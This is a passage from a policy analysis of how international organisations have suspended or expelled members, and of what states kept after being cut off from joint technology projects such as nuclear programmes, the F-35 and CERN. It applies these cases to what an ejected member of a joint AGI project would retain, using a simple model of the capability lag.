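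By then the three juntas had formed their own alliance and, in January 2024, announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. They left on 29 January 2025, after the year's notice that the treaty requires. ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep recognising the three countries' passports and to keep trade open, and all three countries stayed in the monetary union. This fits the finding that withdrawal does limited material harm. ECOWAS lost three founding members and most of its influence over when they would hold elections. In September 2025 the three also announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, though Vabulas said in December that the court had not yet received formal notice.

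Niger's earlier suspensions ended with an elected government. In October 2009 ECOWAS suspended the country because President Mamadou Tandja had rewritten the constitution to stay in office, a rare case of action against an incumbent. Soldiers removed Tandja the following February, and the African Union then suspended Niger too. The junta held elections in which its own leaders did not stand, handed power to the winner in April 2011, and Niger got its seats back. Outside pressure may have helped, but the officers had promised from the start to leave. The junta that took power in 2023 wanted to stay, and it could turn to two neighbouring juntas and Russia.

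Madagascar took longer. Andry Rajoelina took power there in 2009, and the African Union readmitted the country in 2014, after an election that southern African mediators had kept him out of. He won the next election, in 2018, and was president until soldiers overthrew him in October 2025.

A later African charter forbids people who seize power to stand in the election that restores constitutional order, but the Union has not held to this rule. It readmitted Egypt in 2014 after Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who had removed the elected president a year earlier, won an election with almost no opposition. Egypt had not joined the charter, but the Union's leaders had endorsed the same principle. Gabon's coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, won about 95% of the vote in April 2025, and the Union lifted the suspension within three weeks. Suspension on these terms may well encourage coup leaders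 to hold elections sooner, since an election ends the penalty, but it does not require them to risk losing.

### Syria and the Arab League

The Arab League first drew von Borzyskowski and Vabulas to the subject. They told Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that they were surprised to see its mostly autocratic governments suspend Libya and Syria in 2011 for violence against protesters, when some of those governments had also used violence against protesters.

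Regional rivalry explains much of why the Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 but took no action against Bahrain. Saudi Arabia and Qatar wanted President Bashar al-Assad gone, partly because he was Iran's main Arab ally. When Bahrain's monarchy crushed protests earlier that year, Saudi and Emirati forces went in to support it.

Eighteen of the Arab League's 22 members backed the suspension of Syria in November 2011. The League then imposed economic sanctions and, in 2013, let the opposition take Syria's chair at a summit. None of this stopped the war, which the UN estimates killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years. Iran and later Russia gave Assad the money, weapons and air power he needed, and the League could offer nothing comparable in return for good behaviour.

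Arab League members began to give up on isolating Syria well before 2023. The United Arab Emirates reopened its embassy in Damascus in 2018, and other governments wanted help with refugees and with the smuggling of captagon, an amphetamine made in Syria on an industrial scale. The League readmitted Syria on 7 May 2023, while Assad was still in power and had met none of its main demands. He made few concessions afterwards, but a count of suspended states that came back would still include Syria. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, when Russia was occupied in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened his Lebanese ally, Hezbollah.

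### Can members remove the strongest among them?

The Security Council's permanent members can veto their own expulsion, and they have also used the veto to save another state from expulsion. In October 1974 ten of the Council's fifteen members voted to expel South Africa over apartheid, but the United States, Britain and France vetoed the proposal. The General Assembly got around the veto in November. It had already rejected the South African delegation's credentials, and its president now ruled that the delegation therefore could not take part. Members upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. South Africa remained a member of the UN but did not sit in the Assembly again until 1994.

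The Assembly has even used credentials to remove a government from a permanent seat on the Security Council. In 1971 it voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the communist government in Beijing as China's representative and to remove the delegates of the government in Taiwan, which until then had held China's seat and veto. This worked because a rival government already controlled nearly all of China. It would not work against a permanent member whose government nobody seriously disputes.

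The Arab League suspended Egypt, its most populous member, in 1979 after Egypt made peace with Israel, and moved the League's headquarters from Cairo to Tunis. The other members were nearly united, and several had oil money. But Egypt could rely on large-scale American aid, and it kept the peace treaty. The League readmitted it in 1989 on Egypt's terms.

Excluding Russia from the G8, the annual meeting of leading industrial powers, was much simpler because the group had no treaty, secretariat or voting rule. On 24 March 2014, a few days after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven leaders announced that they would not attend the summit planned for Sochi and would meet without Russia until it changed course. The seven had met for two decades before Russia joined, and Russia produced only about 3% of the world's output. They held their summit in Brussels that June. Russia kept Crimea, and it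 stayed in the larger G20, where China, India, Brazil and South Africa opposed excluding it.

Most organisations cannot lose their leading member so easily. Organisations usually survive withdrawals, but the departure of a founding member raises the risk of collapse, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Governments that consider removing such a member have to ask how much of the organisation would remain.

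NATO has an extreme form of this problem. Its treaty has no clause on suspension or expulsion, and its members decide by consensus, so an accused ally could block any action against itself. Portugal remained a member under dictatorship, as did Greece and Turkey under military rule. When Portugal's 1974 revolution brought Communists into the government, the allies temporarily excluded it from their nuclear planning but let it remain a member.

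In January 2026 President Donald Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, and announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. NATO's members had not planned for a threat from the United States. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on another ally would end NATO, but she did not suggest that the alliance could expel the United States. On 21 January Trump ruled out force in a speech at Davos, and he dropped the tariffs later that day after talks with NATO's secretary general.

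If he had gone ahead, the other 31 members could have tried to invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which would have required all of them to agree, or each could have left NATO on a year's notice and signed a new treaty without the United States. The other members of the G8 did something similar in an afternoon. But the United States accounts for well over half of the allies' military spending, and an American officer has always commanded NATO's forces in Europe. A new alliance would have had to start without the satellites, transport aircraft and most of the nuclear weapons that NATO relied on. A joint AGI project in which the United States held the largest share of the votes and the chips would be just as hard to continue without it.

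## What happened when partners in a joint technology project were cut off?

A partner cut off from a joint technology project usually leaves with something the other members badly want back, unlike Russia when it left the Council of Europe or Cuba when it lost its place in the OAS. The partner keeps its held assets, meaning the documents, equipment, material and trained people it already has. It loses its continuing access, meaning whatever it received only while it belonged, such as new designs, spare parts or the use of a shared machine. The five cases below differ in which of the two mattered more.

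### Britain and the American bomb

Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, in 1941. Roosevelt proposed a joint project soon afterwards, but according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Within a year the American programme had overtaken theirs, and Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. By then the Americans were reluctant to cooperate. In August 1943 the two governments agreed at Quebec to pool their work and not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent.

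More than twenty British scientists went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the wartime American Manhattan Project designed the bomb. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category of "restricted data", both civilian and military. Anyone who passed such data to a foreign country could face the death penalty. Most members of Congress had not known about the Quebec Agreement when they voted for the Act. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build one alone.

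Under their agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes how the returning scientists wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the laboratory's work. The most useful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who remembered the work unusually well because he had been describing it to Soviet intelligence. He had also taken papers with him.

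The manual saved less work than the team had hoped. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they did not know how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The shaped explosive charges that squeeze the bomb's core shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. William Penney, who led the work, also changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. The British wanted to finish assembling the bomb in flight, and they feared that the original core might start a chain reaction during assembly. In 1944 the planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

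Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, six years after the Act. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. The Act caused only part of the delay. Britain had to make its own plutonium, and its first production reactor did not start until October 1950, so even a complete set of American drawings would not have brought the test forward by much. Other British government departments were also slow to release skilled staff.

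The United States could not break completely with Britain, because it needed uranium. Most of the West's supply came from the Belgian Congo, and Britain was receiving half of it under wartime arrangements. The American programme was short of ore, while Britain had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons and little use for it yet. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound.

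They changed their minds. The United States got all the Congo's uranium output for two years and the right to use most of the British stockpile. Britain also gave up its say over the use of the bomb. In return it received a limited exchange of technical information, on terms that Lovett thought "heavily loaded in our favor".

This was a poor bargain for Britain, because the Americans could stop the information at any time but Britain could not easily get its ore or its veto back. In December 1949, the newspaper report *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* described a draft deal under which Britain would give up making bombs in return for American secrets. Fuchs confessed to spying a few weeks later, and the talks collapsed.

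Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Brown emphasises the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb that November, so there was little point in withholding information the British had worked out for themselves.

### Why a blueprint was not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. People can write down explicit knowledge, which lets them copy it and send it abroad. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. People learn it by working alongside someone who has it, or by trial and error. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

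If tacit knowledge matters, a state with a detailed drawing of a bomb and the right nuclear material will still have to repeat much of the original work, and its copy may differ from the original. If explicit knowledge were enough, the state could build the bomb quickly.

The history of Los Alamos suggests that skill mattered a great deal. The idea of the bomb was largely in place by early 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, most of them working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the 1995 article, also reports interviews with American weapons designers from the 1980s. Even with the world's fastest computers, they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it.

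The first Soviet atomic bomb project is the best test of how well a country can copy a weapon from documents. Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb, but no Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos. The project's chief designer, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. They tested their copy in 1949, four years after receiving the documents.

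In the Soviet case, the difficulty of designing a bomb is hard to separate from the difficulty of making plutonium. The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore, is a better test of the design problem alone, because it opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's data and the American stock of nuclear material. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left the tower holding the bomb still standing. Its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected explosion, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, so some of the failures came from ambition rather than inexperience.

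Tacit knowledge seems to explain why neither Britain nor the Soviet Union could simply follow instructions, but it does less to explain why some countries took longer than others. Britain had people who had helped to build the bomb, yet it took five years from the start of its programme, while the Soviet Union worked from documents and took four. Money and urgency probably explain that difference, since Stalin gave his programme everything it asked for and Britain was close to bankruptcy. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against using these histories to estimate how many months or years a bomb takes.

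A partner that leaves early also takes the valuable explicit knowledge that the technology can be built. The Manhattan Project pursued two fissile materials and two bomb designs because nobody knew which would work, but later programmes could choose one of each.

### China after the Soviet advisers left

Khrushchev agreed to help China with nuclear energy in 1954. Shen and Xia, who worked from Chinese and Russian archives, argue that he did so because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a struggle at home. In 1957 he promised China a prototype bomb. By then China had Western-trained physicists such as Qian Sanqiang, who, according to the Nuclear Museum, spent more than a decade in France with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. The Soviet Union gave China a research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), design data for a uranium enrichment plant and general training for thousands of engineers.

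The Soviet Union was much less generous with the bomb itself. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". In 1958 China shelled islands held by the rival government on Taiwan, and the crisis alarmed Khrushchev. He withdrew the promise of a prototype in June 1959, and all the Soviet specialists on the weapons programme had gone home by August 1960. Two weapons designers shredded their papers before they left, but the Chinese got useful data on implosion from the pieces they could still read.

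China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after Khrushchev broke his promise and four years after the last Soviet advisers left. Several hundred thousand people had worked on the programme, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. The programme ran into much the same problems as the American, Soviet and British ones, with explosive lenses, with the device that starts the chain reaction, and with bubbles in the metal castings.

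Historians disagree about how much the earlier Soviet aid helped China. Soviet officials and scientists claimed to have saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure, drawing on the Chinese researchers Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, and calls foreign aid a hindrance in the longer run. Shen and Xia think the Soviet aid laid the foundation for China's nuclear industry.

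China's choice of bomb material supports Shen and Xia. The American, Soviet, British and French programmes had all used plutonium for their first tests. China used enriched uranium because its enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the Soviets had designed and largely equipped, was much nearer completion than its plutonium reactor when the advisers left. The Soviet Union could not take the plant back when it stopped helping. The claim of 15 years still looks far too high, since the whole Chinese programme took nine.

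Iraq shows what can happen to a country that has the equipment but lacks the people. It began a nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, presses, cameras and computer programs from Western companies. An Israeli air raid destroyed a reactor in 1981, and the programme was also short of skilled staff. By 1991 Iraq had produced several designs, each better than the last, but had not built a bomb.

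Soviet and Chinese forces fought on their common border in 1969, by which time China had both atomic and hydrogen bombs. The two countries' friendship would probably have ended even if Khrushchev had handed over the prototype, so withholding it probably did little to cause the split. For the Soviet Union, the refusal at least delayed the point at which a hostile neighbour had nuclear weapons, though probably by only a few years.

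### Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that several allied countries helped to pay for and build. Turkey joined the project in 1999, became a full development partner in 2002 with a contribution of $175 million, and planned to buy 100 aircraft, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's components, including parts of the fuselage, engine and landing gear.

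In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, for about $2.5 billion. The Pentagon feared that an S-400 operating near F-35s would let Russia learn how to detect them. Turkey proposed a joint technical group to study the risk, and the United States refused. The first S-400 parts landed in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced that Turkey was out of the F-35 programme.

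Turkey formally took delivery of its first F-35 in Texas in 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training. The six jets built for Turkey are still in storage there. SigmaLive's *Συνομιλίες Άγκυρας-Ουάσιγκτον για έξι F-35 της Τουρκίας* puts Turkey's payment for them at about $1.4 billion. That would be more than $230 million each, well above the normal price, so the figure probably includes other payments to the programme. The US Air Force bought eight more jets meant for Turkey.

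The Pentagon estimated that moving the Turkish work to other suppliers would cost it $500 million to $600 million, and that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion of work over the life of the programme. The replacements took time to arrange, and Turkish factories went on supplying parts into 2022, three years after the announcement. This continued dependence was awkward for the United States, but not enough to make it reverse its decision.

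Making parts for a fighter teaches a company to work to very fine tolerances, but much less about how to design the whole aircraft, its radar-absorbing surfaces or its software. Turkey had started work on its own fighter, now called KAAN, in 2010, long before the break. It first flew in February 2024, and as of 2025 Turkey planned the first deliveries for 2028. The early aircraft use American engines, so the United States can delay KAAN too. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, complained that Congress was blocking the engine licences. That October, Turkey agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. More than seven years after its removal, Turkey still has no stealth fighter in service.

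Turkey still kept the S-400s, so for years the sanction protected the aircraft but did not change Turkish policy. At the end of November 2026 the defence minister, Yaşar Güler, told the Pentagon that Turkey was ready to give them up. On 1 December President Trump told reporters that "we're going to get Turkey the F-35s".

Several obstacles remain. An American law of December 2019 forbids the Pentagon to transfer F-35s, their parts or their technical data to Turkey. The secretaries of defence and state can waive the ban only after certifying to Congress in writing that Turkey has met certain conditions, according to enikos.gr's *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026). JNS's *US envoy* reports that Tom Barrack, the American ambassador, has said Turkey must neither operate nor possess the S-400. As of 3 December, nobody had announced where the missiles would go, and Russia says any transfer needs its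 approval. The United States also imposed separate sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency in 2020, and lifting them requires Congress, which Democrats will control from 3 January 2027, according to UNN's *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s* (2026).

The two sides may also want different things. Güler has asked to return to the programme and to buy 100 aircraft on the original terms. El Cronista's *F-35 fighter jets* (2026) describes Turkey as buying the jets like any other customer, which would not restore the factory work. Barrack suggested around December 2025 that the dispute would take four to six months to settle, which is a reason for caution about the new deadline.

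### Russia and CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider. Russia was never a member, but it had observer status, and its institutes had supplied equipment and staff for decades under cooperation agreements. In March 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status because of its invasion of Ukraine, which also led the Council of Europe to expel Russia. They let the main cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024 rather than cancel it early.

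About 500 scientists attached to Russian institutes lost their access to CERN, and those living nearby lost the basis for their French or Swiss residence permits. Russian physicists employed by universities elsewhere could carry on, because the decision applied to institutes rather than nationality. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, an international body funded mostly by Russia. Ukraine objected to that exception.

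Losing its Russian partners caused CERN real but manageable problems. Russian institutes had promised equipment for an upgrade of the collider, and CERN had to find roughly 40 million Swiss francs to replace their contribution. The collaborations running the experiments had to reassign Russian duties to other teams, which was easier because they had more than two years' notice. They also spent about a year arguing over how to credit Russian institutes on their papers, and held papers back from journals in the meantime. CERN kept the equipment Russia had already delivered, including most of the tens of thousands of lead tungstate crystals that one of its two largest detectors uses to measure particles.

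Russia can still read CERN's results, because CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires that its findings be "published or otherwise made generally available". Russian physicists therefore lost very little explicit knowledge, but they lost the chance to run the collider, choose its experiments and train students on it. Russia has no prospect of building a comparable collider. The smaller one it is building at Dubna works at far lower energies and is suited to different questions. The break has mostly hurt the physicists. It has done no visible harm to the Russian state, because particle physics of this kind has little military or commercial value.

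### North Korea and the right to demand things back

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert it to weapons, is the only organisation among these cases with an explicit right to recover what it has handed over. Under Article XII of its Statute, if a state breaks the conditions of an Agency project and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Agency may end its help and withdraw any material and equipment that it or a member supplied for the project. Its Board of Governors can also call for the return of these items when it reports a state to the UN Security Council. Under Article XVIII, a state that leaves the Agency is still bound by its obligations under a project agreement.

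North Korea joined the Agency in 1974 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1985. Inspectors who arrived in 1992 found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. In June 1994 the Board cut off all technical help except medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the Agency.

The right of return was nearly useless here, because the Agency had supplied little that mattered. North Korea had built its main reactor at Yongbyon itself, modeled on a 1950s British reactor whose design Britain had made public. It had trained many of its scientists at Dubna. The clause covers only supplied goods, not the plutonium a state makes in its own reactor or the skills of its engineers.

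A separate deal with the United States in October 1994 did more. North Korea froze its plants and let inspectors watch about 8,000 used fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two modern reactors. The rods were to leave the country only as the new reactors arrived, and those were never finished, so the rods were still at Yongbyon when the deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea broke the seals, expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Other members still have not settled whether it left lawfully.

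North Korea then extracted the plutonium and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, less than four years later. The explosion was under one kiloton, far smaller than planned. That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that a first design is hard, although the other early programmes they describe all succeeded at their first test. North Korea's second test, in 2009, was several times larger.

The Agency lost access for its inspectors, briefly regained it between 2007 and 2009, and has since relied largely on satellite images. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the 2006 test. International inspectors have removed nuclear material from Iraq against its government's will, but only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to give the material up.

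### What the five cases show together

| Partner | Held assets | Continuing access lost | Time to do without | Cost to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | Los Alamos veterans, a manual written from memory, uranium ore | American data and designs | 6 years | Had to bargain for ore |
| China, 1959–60 | Reactor, unfinished enrichment plant, trained engineers | Prototype bomb, advisers | 4 to 5 years | A nuclear-armed rival |
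| Turkey, 2019 | Factories and skilled workers | 100 aircraft, orders for parts | Over 7 years, not finished | $500–600 million |
| Russia at CERN, 2024 | Trained physicists, published results | The collider | No substitute in prospect | About 40 million Swiss francs |
| North Korea, 1994 and 2003 | Reactor, reprocessing plant, used fuel | Minor Agency help, promised oil and reactors | Under 4 years after leaving the NPT | Inspectors' access |

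When a partner was cut off, the location of the assets on the day of the break mattered far more than any legal right to them. The United States kept Turkey's F-35s, which were on its soil, and the British records at Los Alamos, while North Korea kept the fuel rods at Yongbyon. Only the United States recovered something important from its partner's territory, and it had to bargain for it. This was uranium ore held in Britain.

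The three governments that wanted a bomb all got one within about six years of being cut off. Turkey and the Russian physicists did worse, probably because of what they were trying to obtain. A country that has tested one bomb has much of what it wanted, even if the design is crude. An air force needs hundreds of matching parts, regular software updates and aircraft that can survive the latest defences. A physicist needs access to a particular machine. Continuing access mattered most to partners that needed a steady supply or a facility nobody could duplicate.

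How much the side that cut off a partner lost depended on what that partner had been contributing. Money could replace Turkish factories and Russian equipment. The United States had no quick alternative to Congolese uranium, so it resumed negotiations within about a year. For the Soviet Union and the IAEA, the larger loss was influence, since they no longer had any leverage over, or much information about, a programme that continued without them.

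Five cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than this. They are also a biased sample, because a partner that gives up after being cut off never tests a bomb and is easier to overlook. South Korea and Taiwan both dropped weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under American pressure, which included threats to their nuclear supplies and, in South Korea's case, to the alliance. Unlike China and North Korea, both depended on the United States for their defence.

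The motives differed too. The United States was guarding a monopoly in 1946 and had no complaint about British conduct. Khrushchev was falling out with an ally, CERN's members were protesting against a war, and North Korea chose to leave. Only Turkey's removal closely resembles expelling a misbehaving member from a project that continues without it, and Turkey had broken no rule of the programme itself. We also cannot observe what would have happened without these breaks. Britain might have tested a bomb in 1950 with American help, or it might have accepted American protection and never built one.

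The technologies also advanced slowly compared with AI. Britain's copy of a 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1952, although the United States exploded its first hydrogen device only four weeks later. Making plutonium or enriched uranium took years, whatever the partner knew, which probably accounts for much of the delay in Britain and China. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a nuclear state needs besides the will, including fissile material, specialists, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project. A cut-off partner that already had most of the items on such a list would not have to wait six years.

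## What would an ejected member of an AGI project keep, and for how long would it matter?

How much an ejected member keeps depends on how much the project shared with it. Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network, shared a lot. Its members had free access to all its inventions and technical data and could own the ground stations on their soil, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes the early Intelsat as one pattern for an AGI project. A member that left would have kept the data and any ground stations it owned, but the stations were little use without the satellites, which Intelsat owned.

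A joint AGI project could copy that arrangement by keeping its best models on its own computers and letting members use them remotely.

### What the state would hold

The table assumes that the project gives members the models themselves, without special technical controls. Split keys or a kill switch could change the answers for weights and chips.

| Held asset | Can the project recall it? | Can the project disable it? | How it ages |
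|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | No | Newer models overtake it within months, but it can still do everything it could before |
| Training know-how | No | No | Loses value as methods change |
| Data | No | No | Slowly |
| Chips on its soil | Only if the host agrees | No, but it can stop supplying new ones | Over several years |
| Returning nationals | No, but it can offer them jobs | No | Their knowledge dates from the day they left |
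| Products made with the models | No | Rarely | A drug formula hardly ages, while a software attack fails once users install the fix |

A model's weights would be easy for an ejected member to keep because they take up little storage. Z.ai, a Beijing company, built its GLM-5.4 model on another model with 750 billion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At one byte per weight, that is about 750 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Outsiders could not tell how many copies a government had made, so they could not verify a promise to delete them.

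An ejected state with a copy of the project's model would have the same freedom as users of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, makes the same point about GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model.

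An ejected member that kept the project's base weights could also improve the model if it had enough chips and engineers for post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished one. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

Training know-how mainly saves its holder from repeating experiments. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments rather than on the final training run, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. An ejected member would know which experiments had worked and could skip the failures, but it would not learn the results of later ones.

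Outsiders often rediscover such methods anyway. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several competitors released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. A former member's know-how may therefore put it only months ahead of a capable outsider.

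The most valuable data might be the models' own answers. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's output, a technique usually called distillation, and they don't need much of it. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for R1. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8%.

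A member that never held the project's weights could therefore still leave with part of the models' ability, if it had saved enough of their answers to train its own. American companies already face this problem. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation. A project would find it harder to tell copying from ordinary work if its members used the models heavily.

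Chips are different because nobody can copy them. A host government could seize a data centre on the day of its ejection, just as North Korea kept its fuel rods. The chips would work for years, but the state would need other suppliers to replace or add to them. Nvidia's new Rubin R200 performs up to 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion calculations a second) when running models, while Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT offers 2 at low precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Companies measure these peaks in different ways, but a state that had to switch from Nvidia's chip to Huawei's would need many times more chips for the same work.

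The project could compete for an ejected member's researchers by offering its nationals jobs and residence permits, much as CERN went on working with Russian physicists employed elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power, and guesses that pay partly explains why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. The project would still lose some of the ejected member's researchers, and it would have to decide whether it trusted those who stayed.

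### Why a copied model is more than a blueprint

The British scientists left Los Alamos with a description of the bomb, but a member that left an AGI project with the model weights would have the finished product. A copy of the weights performs as well as the original on suitable chips, and the state running it doesn't need to know how the project trained the model.

The copy of the model can also replace some of the expert help an ejected member loses. When the Soviet advisers left China in 1960, they took their skills with them. A good model can write and debug the software for a training run, explain published methods and suggest why an experiment failed, and it can do this for thousands of engineers at once. Distillation can also transfer a skill from one model to another without anyone having to put that skill into words. The ejected member would then keep much of what MacKenzie and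 Spinardi called tacit knowledge.

An ejected state could not get all the know-how it needs from a model it kept. The model can supply the project's confidential methods only if the project trained it on them or the state has the documents to show it. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months takes practice, and so does judging which research ideas are worth running on them. The state also needs the chips themselves, just as Britain needed plutonium for its bomb.

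Model weights also fall behind their competitors much faster than bombs do. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in a global ranking of model intelligence in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### A simple model of the gap

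Suppose that on the day of ejection the state and the project have equally good models. The project then improves at g points a year on some scale of ability, and the state improves at a fraction r of that pace. After t years the project has gained gt points and the state rgt, so the gap between them is

gap = gt − rgt = g(1 − r)t

Dividing the gap by g, the project's rate of progress, gives the lag in years. After t years, the state's models are as good as the project's were (1 − r)t years earlier, where r is the state's rate of progress as a fraction of the project's. Because g cancels out, the lag after a given number of years depends only on r.

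We can measure g on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Its later estimate, for the period starting in September 2024, is 14 points a year. If the ejected state progresses at one third of the project's speed (r = ⅓), it is 15 × ⅔ = 10 points behind after one year, which is 8 months of the project's progress. After two years it is 20 points, or 16 months, behind. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured r for an ejected state.

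| State's pace (r) | Behind after 1 year | Behind after 2 years | Time needed, after year 1, to reach the project's level at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 15 points, 12 months | 30 points, 24 months | Never |
| ⅓ | 10 points, 8 months | 20 points, 16 months | 2 years |
| ½ | 7.5 points, 6 months | 15 points, 12 months | 1 year |
| 1 (same pace) | 0 | 0 | None |

For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026 are about 8 points apart.

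The last column uses scaling01's distinction, from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level, which in this model is (1 − r)t/r. If r is one third, a state that is 8 months behind on the first measure is two years behind on the second. A government deciding whether to risk ejection should care more about the second.

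If the project had given the state only older models, the state would start with a lag, and that lag has to be added to every figure in the table.

### Checking the model against 2026

The closest existing equivalents of an ejected member are the companies that make open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. They have good models but far fewer chips than the leaders. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. If their r were well below 1, they would have fallen further behind every year.

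Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

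The stricter figure fits the rest of their data better. They also found an average gap of 8 points, which the frontier covers in six to seven months at 14 or 15 points a year. Even this estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks that developers can't practise on, and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

Other tests had similar results. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI put the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

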